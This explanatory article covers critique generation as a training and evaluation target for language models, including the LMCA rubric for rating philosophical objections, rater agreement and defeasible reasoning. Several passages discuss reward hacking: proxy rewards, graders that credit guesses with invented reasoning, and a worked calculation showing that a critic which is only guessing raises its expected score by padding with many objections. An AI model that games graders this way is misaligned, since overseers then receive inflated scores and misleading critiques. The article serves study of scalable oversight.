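# Critique generation as a training and evaluation target for AI systems

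## What critique generation is and why models are trained to do it

Critique generation is the task of writing one or more objections to a given text. The text, called the position, may be a one-line claim, a philosophical argument, a solution to a mathematics problem, a piece of code or a scientific paper. The objections form a critique, and the language model that writes it is the critic. Researchers test models on this task to learn how well they find flaws, and train models on it so that the critics can help people or other models do better work. Both uses require a score for each critique, and trustworthy scores are hard to obtain.

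### The parts of the task

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example short enough to show in full. The position is a mock proof that one can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers, following David Hume, hold to be impossible. It runs: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, since they concern only what a person believes and whether her beliefs are true.

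One objection in the dataset is that the premise about Bertie and Madeline already contains an "ought". This objection fails because a report of someone's moral belief is not itself a moral claim. A person with no moral views could report what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Three expert raters gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another objection places the "ought" in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion follows only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

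Both objections share the verdict that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought", and both concern a premise the argument needs, but only one of the stated reasons is right. In critique generation, an objection is valid if it identifies a real flaw in what the position says. (Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and the Aunt Dahlia argument is valid in that sense.) An objection to something sound is a false alarm, and a real flaw that the critic does not report is a missed flaw.

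In this example the score came from a judge, meaning a person or model that rates a critique. An evaluator can also use a reference label. If a programmer has planted a bug in a piece of code, the evaluator only has to check whether the critique mentions that bug. A third option is to score the critique by its effect rather than its wording. The author model, which wrote the position, reads the critique and revises its text, and the critique earns credit if the new version is better.

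Critics often perform several related tasks, which have different inputs and outputs.

| Task | The model receives | The model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a critique | a position | a text that points out flaws |
| Giving a verdict | a position | "right" or "wrong" |
| Rating a critique | a position and a critique of it | a score for the critique |
| Revising | a position and a critique of it | a new version of the position |

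Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained single models on all four, using short summaries as the positions. They made the models critique even perfect summaries, and relied on a separate yes-or-no estimate to show whether a critique was worth asking for. Without a verdict of this kind, a critic told to object will also object to sound work.

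A published score can also measure how well a model rates objections without measuring how well it writes them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of how well models handle philosophical and similar argument. A collection of objections that experts have rated accounts for 60% of the index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes that part of the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model could do well on that part without ever having written an objection. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of writing later.

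### Training, rewards and their errors

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on examples of the output they want, such as positions paired with human-written critiques, so that it becomes more likely to produce those tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token imitation with methods that work on whole responses.

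Reinforcement learning is the main method of that kind. The model writes outputs of its own, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, does this by comparison. The critic writes several critiques of the same position, and the algorithm turns each critique's reward *r* into an advantage *A*:

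*A* = (*r* − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose four critiques earn scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training raises the probability of the critique that earned 7 and lowers that of the critique that earned 3. Only score differences within the group count, so a judge does no harm by adding the same undeserved point to every critique, but it does harm by scoring the wrong kind of critique higher.

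Developers obtain the reward in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against unit tests, which are small checks that the code works correctly. Developers can also prompt a language model to act as judge. Human rating is good but slow and expensive, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) gives this as the reason model judges have become more common. It also reviews evidence against assuming that these judges are reliable. Researchers have found biases towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular place in a list. In one comparison with human exam graders, only the largest models came reasonably close, and they still tended to mark leniently.

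Aunt Dahlia is another example of this. When Cooper and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to rate the failed objection, it accepted that reporting a moral belief implicitly makes a moral claim, and gave the objection an overall score of 0.9. Newer models generally do better. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, but in August 2026 the best models still scored well below the level of agreement among the experts.

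All these rewards are proxies. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors, without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says more formally that it occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward, *r̃*, while their true quality, *r\**, gets worse. This definition is slightly narrower because it excludes cases where the measured score rises and true quality stays the same.

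Verifiable rewards also have errors, because they check so little. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a careful derivation from a guess with invented reasoning. Critics trained on a verdict reward have a similar problem, because the reward depends only on whether the critic correctly calls the position right or wrong. This reward is easy to compute, since it needs only a label for each position, but it would give the same score to both objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument.

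### Why people train critics

OpenAI's early work on critics started from a limit of human feedback. People can train a model by comparing its outputs only if they can tell which is better, and this becomes less likely as models take on harder work. If raters miss a certain kind of flaw, training may teach the model to produce work that looks good but has that flaw. Supervising models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate is the general problem researchers call scalable oversight. A critic that points out flaws may help, because confirming a flaw usually takes less effort than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a function that is supposed to open files only inside one directory, and checks this by comparing the start of the file's path with the directory's name. A reviewer could easily miss the flaw, but once the critic points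 out that a second directory with a similar name would also pass the check, a programmer can confirm the security hole in a minute.

In the earliest tests, by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a critic's help. Critiques help only if their objections are valid, or if the reader can at least reject the invalid ones. A critic that invents a convincing flaw can leave the reader worse off than having no critic.

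Critiques are also useful for training models on tasks that have no answer key. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has brought fast progress in mathematics and programming, but a short story or a long research report has no correct version for a program to compare it with. A judge can still score such a text, but Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that the author model cannot learn from the number which part failed or what change would help. A critique can supply both, and it can also yield training data. In their method, the critic comments on a first draft, the author model revises it, and the researchers keep the revisions that a comparison finds better than the originals. They then train the author model on these pairs so that it learns to write more like the revised text from the start. Researchers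 could also reward a critic according to how a judge rates the quality of its objections, which would train skill in argument on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Critics can also be used only to improve answers through revision, without training the author model. The user asks for a draft, a critic points out problems, and the author model tries again. Developers can train critics for this purpose with a revision reward, which depends on how good the revised answer is. This reward can be a poor measure of the critique, because a capable author model may improve its answer without using the critique, and a weak one may fail to act on a good critique.

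Kim and colleagues tested how closely critique quality tracks revision quality, using prompts from a creative and practical writing benchmark. When they kept the draft and the reviser fixed and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, a model judge rated the critiques higher, but the revised texts hardly improved on average. When they kept the critique fixed and replaced the reviser with a larger model, the revisions followed the critique more closely and improved much more. Judge scores for critiques and scores for the revised texts can therefore rank the same critics differently, at least in writing tasks, so a claim that a critic is good needs to specify which score it uses. For their own reward, the judge reads the draft, critique and revision together and checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that weakness shrank.

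### Rating arguments when the conclusion stays open

Some questions lack both an answer key and an agreed method for producing one. In a 2026 post, Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual if people can still make progress on them by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. Whether a chemical causes cancer doesn't qualify, because people broadly agree on what evidence would decide it. Cooper and colleagues also include questions about risks from advanced AI, such as how to govern and align AI systems and how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between them. Models tend to do worse at work that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, and the team would like them to become useful on conceptual questions before or alongside developing more dangerous capabilities.

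A trainer cannot reward a model for correctly answering whether utilitarianism is true. The proposal is to rate arguments instead, on the thesis that people can rate arguments with less controversy than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the best action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob might reply that moral intuitions about certain cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley, seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Someone with no settled view of utilitarianism can still say that both replies are sensible, that the first is more central to the theory, and that the second is harder to dispute. These ratings depend on context. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the reply about infinity is nearly irrelevant, and if she has already dealt with the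 trolley cases, just repeating them is a weak reply. The thesis is therefore about arguments in context, where the rater knows what the position's defender has already conceded or answered.

Part of the support for the thesis comes from philosophy, where large debates have seldom ended, yet people on both sides agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks teach those arguments. Cooper and colleagues also ran a test in which four people independently rated 52 critiques of 19 positions on a seven-part rubric, and two more people rated some of the critiques. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings about their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case that supports the thesis, raters came to agree closely on a critique's strength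 even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, since only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Rating this argument is not much more objective than giving an opinion about freedom. The same is true when a position rests openly on a contested belief, such as the existence of God, and the critique simply denies that belief. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences over what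 a text meant.

The test is limited as evidence because four of the six raters wrote the paper and the other two appear in its acknowledgements. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. The raters did not do the same exercise for bottom-line conclusions, so the claim that arguments are *easier* to rate still relies on the general record of philosophy. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but does not eliminate it. They offer little support for the companion thesis, that rating arguments helps people reach better conclusions, beyond observing that people construct and weigh arguments when they want to reach a conclusion.

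### From summaries to philosophy

Proposals for AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, including through debate between two models, date from 2018 or earlier. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, mostly of short stories, encyclopaedia entries and news articles, using supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a critic of code that ChatGPT had written for real users, with contractors planting many of the bugs. The first comparable set of rated critiques of philosophical arguments was the dataset that Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025. It contained 951 critiques of 442 positions, and models had written about half of the critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 positions, with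 2,140 expert ratings.

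## What makes an objection good

Raters of the philosophical dataset, which Cooper and colleagues call Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), use a rubric several pages long. They give each critique seven ratings between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
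| Correctness | how much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | how precisely a reader who makes some effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | how much of the text adds nothing to the objection (0 is best) |
| Single issue | whether the critique sticks to one point (neither end of the scale is better) |
| Overall | how good the critique is, all things considered |

None of the seven corresponds exactly to validity. A critique can be entirely true and still not weaken the argument it targets, for example if it corrects a date that the argument doesn't depend on. Such a critique would have high correctness but a centrality near 0. An objection identifies a real flaw only if its centrality and strength are both above 0, and their product measures how serious the flaw is.

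### Centrality, strength and their product

Centrality and strength are both defined by changes in a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader fully accepts a claim, and a critique attacks some of the assumptions behind it. A centrality of 0.4 means that the reader would lose 40% of their confidence in the claim if those assumptions were false. If the critique targets an argument instead, centrality is the share of the argument's effect on the reader's beliefs that would be lost. Strength is the share of the reader's confidence in the attacked assumptions that the critique removes. The critic's tone doesn't affect strength, so "X is wrong, for these reasons" and "X may not hold, for these reasons" get the same strength score, although overclaiming can lower correctness.

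Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much of the position the critique refutes. The rubric includes a small numerical case. A position holds that claim X has a 50% chance of being true, that claim Y independently has a 50% chance, and that either of them is enough to establish Z. Z fails only if both claims fail, so its probability is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

If a critic refutes X, Z depends on Y alone and its probability drops to 0.5. The centrality of X is the proportion lost:

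(0.75 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 1/3

A critique that attacks only X and refutes it completely has centrality 1/3 and strength 1, so the product is 1/3. If the critic adds an attack on Y that fails completely, the critique targets everything that supports Z, and its centrality rises to 1. The rubric then lowers its strength to the centrality of the successful part divided by the centrality of the whole, which is 1/3. The product is still 1/3, so adding the failed attack doesn't change it.

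The arithmetic also works for partial success. If the critic only halves the reader's confidence in X, from 50% to 25%, the probability of Z drops to 62.5%. This is a relative loss of one sixth, which equals a centrality of 1/3 times a strength of 1/2. But the scores of separate objections can't simply be added together. Refuting X or Y alone scores 1/3, while refuting both scores 1, so an evaluator has to score the critique as a whole.

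When comparing raters or models, Cooper and colleagues use only the product of centrality and strength, because the split between the two is often arbitrary. In their example, a critique argues that approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, fails some criterion, and that this criterion is extremely important. The first claim is right and the second is wrong. Two raters could then identify different targets without either misreading the critique. One could take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria. That claim is central, but the critique doesn't refute it, so centrality is high and strength is low. The other could take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion. The critique refutes that claim, but the claim is unimportant, so centrality is low and strength is high.

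Four people rated a real critique in the dataset, and their ratings show the same effect. The critique rejects the claim that approval voting lets people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. It describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident C will lose but fears B might beat A, she should vote only for A.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
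|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first two raters are 0.27 apart on strength and 0.16 apart on centrality, but their products are almost equal and their overall scores are identical. The fourth rater's product is clearly lower, so multiplying the two scores does not remove every difference between raters. The team kept both scales because they help raters think about a critique and understand each other's scores, but does not try to settle disagreements about either scale alone.

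### The Aunt Dahlia objections, scale by scale

One of the two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument received an overall score near 0 and the other a score near 1, and their other scores show where the difference came from. All three raters gave both objections a centrality of 1, since the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" would fail if either premise contained a moral claim. Both objections also got 0 for dead weight and 1 for single issue, and their clarity scores were all 0.9 or 1. Someone who judged only what the objections targeted and how well they were written could not have told them apart.

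Two objections to the argument about Aunt Dahlia differ in strength and correctness. According to one, the "ought" is in the report of her belief. Raters gave this objection strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1. According to the other, the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and every rater gave this objection 1. To give these scores, a rater has to work out whether reporting a moral belief commits the speaker to a moral claim.

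Two raters gave the failed objection a correctness of 0, which on the rubric's scale means that every statement in it is wrong. But the objection begins by conceding, correctly, that the argument is logically valid, and the raters agreed with its verdict that the argument doesn't bridge the gap. The two may have been following another instruction, to weight errors by their importance to the critique, in which case the false reason outweighed everything else. One of them also gave the objection a strength of 0.1, although under the rubric a critique with zero correctness always has zero strength. If this can happen in such a clear case, small differences between LMCA scores should not carry much weight.

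Philosophers still dispute the underlying question. Toomas Karmo argued that no sound derivation can lead from purely non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion, and Maitzen (1998) disagreed with him in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*. The raters could see that the first objection fails without settling that dispute. Giving the other objection full marks was less neutral, because a philosopher who thinks that a statement about whether someone's beliefs are true is descriptive, whatever the beliefs are about, would have to reject it too.

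### Correctness, clarity and the overall score

To judge correctness, raters check logical and mathematical claims as far as is practical. They check empirical claims only when this is easy, and otherwise estimate how likely the claims are to be true. This is reasonable for philosophy, where few objections depend on statistics, but in a factual field a critic could get credit for a claim that is plausible but made up.

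Clarity depends on whether the text's meaning is precise, and has little to do with how easy the text is to read. A dense but rigorous proof gets the full score of 1. Cooper and colleagues included the score partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that nobody can locate the flaw. This problem is known from research on debates between AI systems. Vague arguments lose points, but a long argument in which every step is precise and one is subtly wrong could still get a 1.

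To get the overall score, raters multiply strength by centrality and then adjust the result. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. Poor presentation can lower the score by much more: a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 instead of 1 if the text is confused and full of errors. A score of 0.5 can therefore describe either a well-presented critique that poses a significant problem for the position or a poorly presented one that refutes it.

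### Rulings on weak and mixed critiques

Much of the rubric deals with objections that look better than they are. The simplest is the generic complaint that a position fails to justify its claims. This would fit almost any text, so it should generally get a strength of 0. Picking out one claim in a long text as unjustified should score slightly higher because it gives the reader some information, but the score stays low unless that claim already looks suspect. To do well, a critic usually has to give a reason for thinking the claim false. Simply disagreeing also scores low. If a position holds that 10% of people isn't many, a critic who replies that 10% is quite a lot needs to explain why it is a lot in that context.

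Appeals to authority do not count towards strength. If the position is dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, a critic gets no credit for reporting that most philosophers reject it. This rule fits poorly with the definition of strength as a loss of confidence, since a reader might sensibly become less confident on learning what the experts think. It makes more sense if the dataset is meant to measure skill in argument. In medicine or engineering, the same rule would deny credit to useful objections, because expert consensus in those fields often summarises evidence that a critic could not reproduce in a paragraph.

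A critic may also attack a claim that isn't part of the position. In the rubric's example, the position is that AI systems can remember everything and that this makes them potentially very dangerous. The critic replies that remembering everything doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous, and describes a harmless system with an excellent memory. This counterexample may well refute the claim that memory always brings danger, so the strength is reasonably high. But the position is only that memory might bring danger, and refuting the stronger claim would barely weaken it, so the centrality and the product of the two scores are very low.

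To apply this ruling, raters must decide what the position claims, and they are told to read it fairly literally. If a text says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extreme candidates has centrality 0, because the text never called that system better overall. When a text has several plausible readings, raters give the most weight to the one on which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings gets a very low score, so a good critique of an ambiguous text often has to address both.

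Raters also discount points that are already "priced in", meaning points that anyone who would write the position must already know and could accept without changing their mind. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, the critic has to name a specific disadvantage, because that person already knows that policies can have them. A point is not priced in just because the rater had already thought of it. Raters are supposed to judge how much the critique would move a reader who has not yet considered any objections.

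The rubric is most lenient towards critiques of mixed quality. If nine tenths of a critique is wrong and the rest is one correct argument, its product of strength and centrality should generally be the same as if the critic had made only the correct argument. The main exception is when the added text changes the meaning of the good point, for example by showing that the critic meant something else. This follows from the X and Y example, where a failed attack did not count against the critique. The rule makes sense for measuring how serious a position's problems are, but as a target for a critic it seems to encourage indiscriminate objections.

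Correctness and the overall score are supposed to counter this. If nine of ten equally prominent arguments are wrong, correctness falls to around 0.1, and the overall score falls as well, perhaps to half of what the good argument would have earned alone. (The dead weight score is no help, because bad arguments do not count as dead weight, and raters are not told to lower the overall score of a critique for raising several issues.)

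Whether halving the score is enough to discourage padding depends on how confident the critic is in its best objection. Suppose a critic has ten possible objections, each with an independent 10% chance of refuting the position completely and no value otherwise. If it submits one, its expected score is 0.1. If it submits all ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so its expected score is about 0.33 even after halving. If the critic is instead 70% sure of one objection, submitting that objection alone has an expected score of 0.7. Adding nine objections with a 10% chance each would raise the chance of success to about 88%, but halving would reduce the expected score to 0.44. The penalty therefore discourages a critic with a good objection from padding it, but a critic that is only guessing still gains by submitting all its objections. To discourage guessing as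 well, an evaluator would have to assess correctness separately or impose a larger penalty.

### Where the critiques and ratings come from

The positions in the 2025 version cover subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. The largest group, 168 of 442, came from books, and another 108 came from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote most of the text in 68 more. The rest came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, other datasets and the team.

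The team used model judges to help select some of the 478 model-written critiques, so the set is not a random sample of what models produce. For these, the team generated a large number of critiques, had its best model judges rate them all, and kept ones on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the critiques deserved it, and made the final selection by hand. This makes the dataset harder for model judges. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post about LMCA, points out that it also makes the bad model-written critiques somewhat more likely than usual to be ones that such judges overrate.

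Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could score fairly well by recognising a critique's style, because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. Except in some early ratings, the human raters could not see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Another limitation is that 163 of the 442 positions have only one rated critique, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

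The August 2026 version is larger, and other researchers have used only part of the data. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, uses 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions. The 2025 version had only 473 critiques not written by models, so this subset must come from a later version. According to Epoch AI, the data are not public and researchers must request access. Anyone comparing two LMCA results should first check that they come from the same set of critiques.

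### How far the raters agreed

A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. When experts differ widely on a critique, they discuss it, and anyone who has overlooked something can add a revised rating. The original rating stays in the dataset, so users can see how much discussion changed the ratings.

Cooper and colleagues measured agreement between raters directly in a test with 52 critiques, 23 of which all six raters scored. They calculated how far each rater's scores were from the group's average after discussion, then took a weighted average of these gaps across the scales, with half the weight on the overall score. A result of 0 would mean perfect agreement. The table gives the range from the closest rater to the furthest.

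| Ratings | Critiques that everyone rated | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

On the whole test set, every rater was closer to the final average after the discussion than any rater had been before it. Some convergence is to be expected, since the raters spent hours discussing their differences and each person's final scores counted towards the average. Rechecking scores also helped. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of hers before she saw anyone else's, and this alone reduced her distance from the later average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the ratings of model judges, but the team's impression was that most of the benefit came from the second look. Many of her first ratings also dated from earlier versions of the rubric. Much of the initial disagreement may therefore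 have come from haste or outdated instructions rather than a real difference of opinion.

Most of the dataset did not get this treatment. In the wider set, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on the 209 critiques they shared, and those of two other team members differed from hers by 0.151 and 0.159 on smaller sets. Ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from hers by about 0.21 on the same critiques. For the 2026 version, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible ratings would correlate with the human scores at only about 0.85, because the human scores are noisy.

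Of the three large disagreements that remained after the discussion, one arose because the raters read the text differently and still found each other's readings implausible. In the dispute over poverty, freedom and the person born without legs, all four raters whose scores Cooper and colleagues published gave the critique a centrality of 1, but their strength scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 and their correctness scores from 0.34 to 0.95. Correctness depended partly on whether the critic was right to call something counterintuitive, which raters using the rubric are supposed to judge by combining their own intuition with their guess about other people's.

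The remaining case shows how hard it can be to decide which objections the writer of a position has already considered. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even for the sake of equality. The four overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A rater could conclude that the critique adds very little, because anyone who proposes forced relocation must have noticed that it restricts people's choices and decided that the benefits justify it. But the position never mentions the loss of freedom, and a reader persuaded by it might hesitate when reminded. The rubric supports both views, since raters must assume that the writer knows the obvious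 and also imagine a reader who has not thought of any objections.

The raters sometimes disagreed about what a text meant, even when one of them had written it. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld, a rater, and the team still debated what its main conclusion was, which determined how central an attack on one of its assumptions would be. In model-written critiques, a model sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed in the next few sentences that it had not understood it. The raters disagreed about how much credit such a point deserved.

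Raters also had to decide how much outside knowledge to use. One position claims that choosing an embryo that will grow into a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act is bad only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the child from that embryo would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for it. A rater who considers only its initial appeal will score the critique higher than one who also weighs those problems. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two but did not always agree on how. They take such cases to support rating arguments in context, because a position that gave more background would have left raters less to guess.

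Even when raters agree about the meaning, the middle of the strength scale is vague. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could usually give a reason for the difference between a score of 0.01 and a score of 0.1, but two people who gave scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 could be almost 0.3 apart without disagreeing about anything concrete. LMCA is therefore better at separating good critiques from bad ones than at ranking mediocre ones.

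The dataset also depends heavily on one person. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. The 2026 version has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 of its critiques, more than half, have only one rating. Having a single main rater makes the scores more consistent, but any peculiarity in how she reads a text or weighs an intuition affects nearly all of the data. Although the dataset had grown by half, still only about 50 critiques had ratings from four to six people in August 2026.

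## How objecting differs from repairing and from arguing for an alternative

None of the LMCA rubric's seven scales measures whether the critic can offer something better, though many other scores for critics depend on this. A critic may argue that a position's conclusion is false, argue that its reasons do not support the conclusion, propose a repair, or defend a rival view. Critiques often mix these in one paragraph, but each needs different evidence, and a critic can succeed at one and fail at the others.

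### Rebutting and undercutting

Most arguments outside mathematics make their conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a good reason to believe that all swans are white, but may later have to give up that belief. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock calls information that forces someone to give up such a belief a defeater, and he distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, such as seeing a black swan or hearing from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the reasons to the conclusion. In Pollock's example, a reliable acquaintance called Simon says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for relying on Herbert's statement, but it doesn't dispute that he made it or give any reason to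 think that all swans are white.

Rebutting is symmetrical. If Herbert's testimony counts against the generalisation about swans, the evidence for the generalisation also counts against his testimony. Undercutting is not symmetrical, since nothing Herbert says about swans bears on his competence. A judge therefore has to weigh a rebuttal against the case for the position, but can often rate an undercutting objection by looking at a single step of the argument.

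A critic can also deny a premise. The formal theory in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) treats this as a separate type of attack, called undermining, but *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a rebuttal. The 2026 system uses language models to turn written arguments into diagrams and tries to mark which attacks are undercuts. Two annotators rated this marking 2.90 out of 3 on average, but only eight of the arguments contained any undercuts, so the test is weak evidence of how well models recognise them.

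Pirozelli and colleagues use the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained" and give the sprinkler as an undercutting objection. The other replies in the table extend their example.

| What the critic does | Reply | What the critic has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the conclusion is false | The rain gauge beside the lawn is empty. | It did not rain. |
| Shows that the reasons do not support it | The sprinkler ran overnight. | The lawn would be wet with or without rain. |
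| Proposes a repair | Mention the road too, which is wet and out of the sprinkler's reach. | The new argument avoids the flaw. |
| Defends a rival view | The night was dry, and the sprinkler wetted the lawn. | This is more likely than rain. |

Some invented numbers show how far apart these tasks are. Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 10% of nights whatever the weather, and that either is enough to wet the lawn. The probability of a wet lawn is then

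1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37

and seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81. Anyone who then learns that the sprinkler ran should go back to 0.3. The wet lawn is no longer evidence of anything, so the objection succeeds completely against the argument, yet rain is as likely as on any other night. An empty rain gauge would bring the probability close to 0. A critic who goes on from the sprinkler to claim that the night was dry will be wrong three times in ten, even though the objection itself was right every time. (On the LMCA rubric, the product of centrality and strength would be 1 if the position is the argument, but about 0.63 if it is the bare claim that it rained.)

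As Pollock points out, nobody can reject the conclusion of a deductive argument while accepting all its premises. So if the final answer to a mathematics problem is false, the solution must contain an error. A failed unit test likewise shows that a piece of code contains an error. In these domains, a critic can reach a correct verdict by working out the answer independently, without finding the flaw.

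### Objecting with nothing better to offer

An objection can succeed even when the conclusion is true and the critic has no better argument for it. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Aberdein's *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* describes a proof of the theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879 and mathematicians accepted for a decade. Kempe correctly showed that every map contains a region with two, three, four or five sides, and thought he had shown that four colours are enough for any map containing such a region. Counterexamples eventually showed that his method failed for five-sided regions, even though four colours were enough for those maps too. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer.

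For more than eighty years, the right response was to stop relying on Kempe's proof and leave the question open. A rule that gave credit only to critics with a better proof would have scored this objection at zero throughout that period, even though it identified the part that needed replacing. Aberdein explains that Appel and Haken's proof is similar in kind to Kempe's but has 1,482 configurations of regions in place of his four.

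Leaving a question open is often reasonable outside mathematics too. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room who hear from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it is not. He concludes that, without further information, they should form no belief about the weather. The second speaker has defeated the first's report without establishing that it is not raining.

A defender can also reply to an objection by defeating it. Once Simon has discredited Herbert, it is reasonable again to believe that all swans are white, without amending the belief. An author model that revises its text after every critique never replies this way.

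### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first person tries to repair the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it, with separate model calls for objection and repair. A definition covers every possible case, so a critic can refute it with a single real counterexample, without offering a better definition.

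The experiment used 20 concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and "game" and ten verbs such as "to lie". Drucker, who is a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each. Each round then had two steps:

1. One model instance read the concept and the current definition, and wrote a concrete, realistic scenario that the definition would misclassify.
2. Another instance read the scenario and revised the definition. Its instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

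The revised definition then went into the next round. In half of the chains, each instance saw only the current definition. In the other half, it also saw all earlier counterexamples and repairs.

In one set of chains, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, played both roles for ten rounds, for a total of 1,200 cycles. In the mixed-model chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash alternated at random for 50 rounds, for a total of 6,000 cycles. Drucker and Mahowald chose these three models, which differed in capability, to cover different developers.

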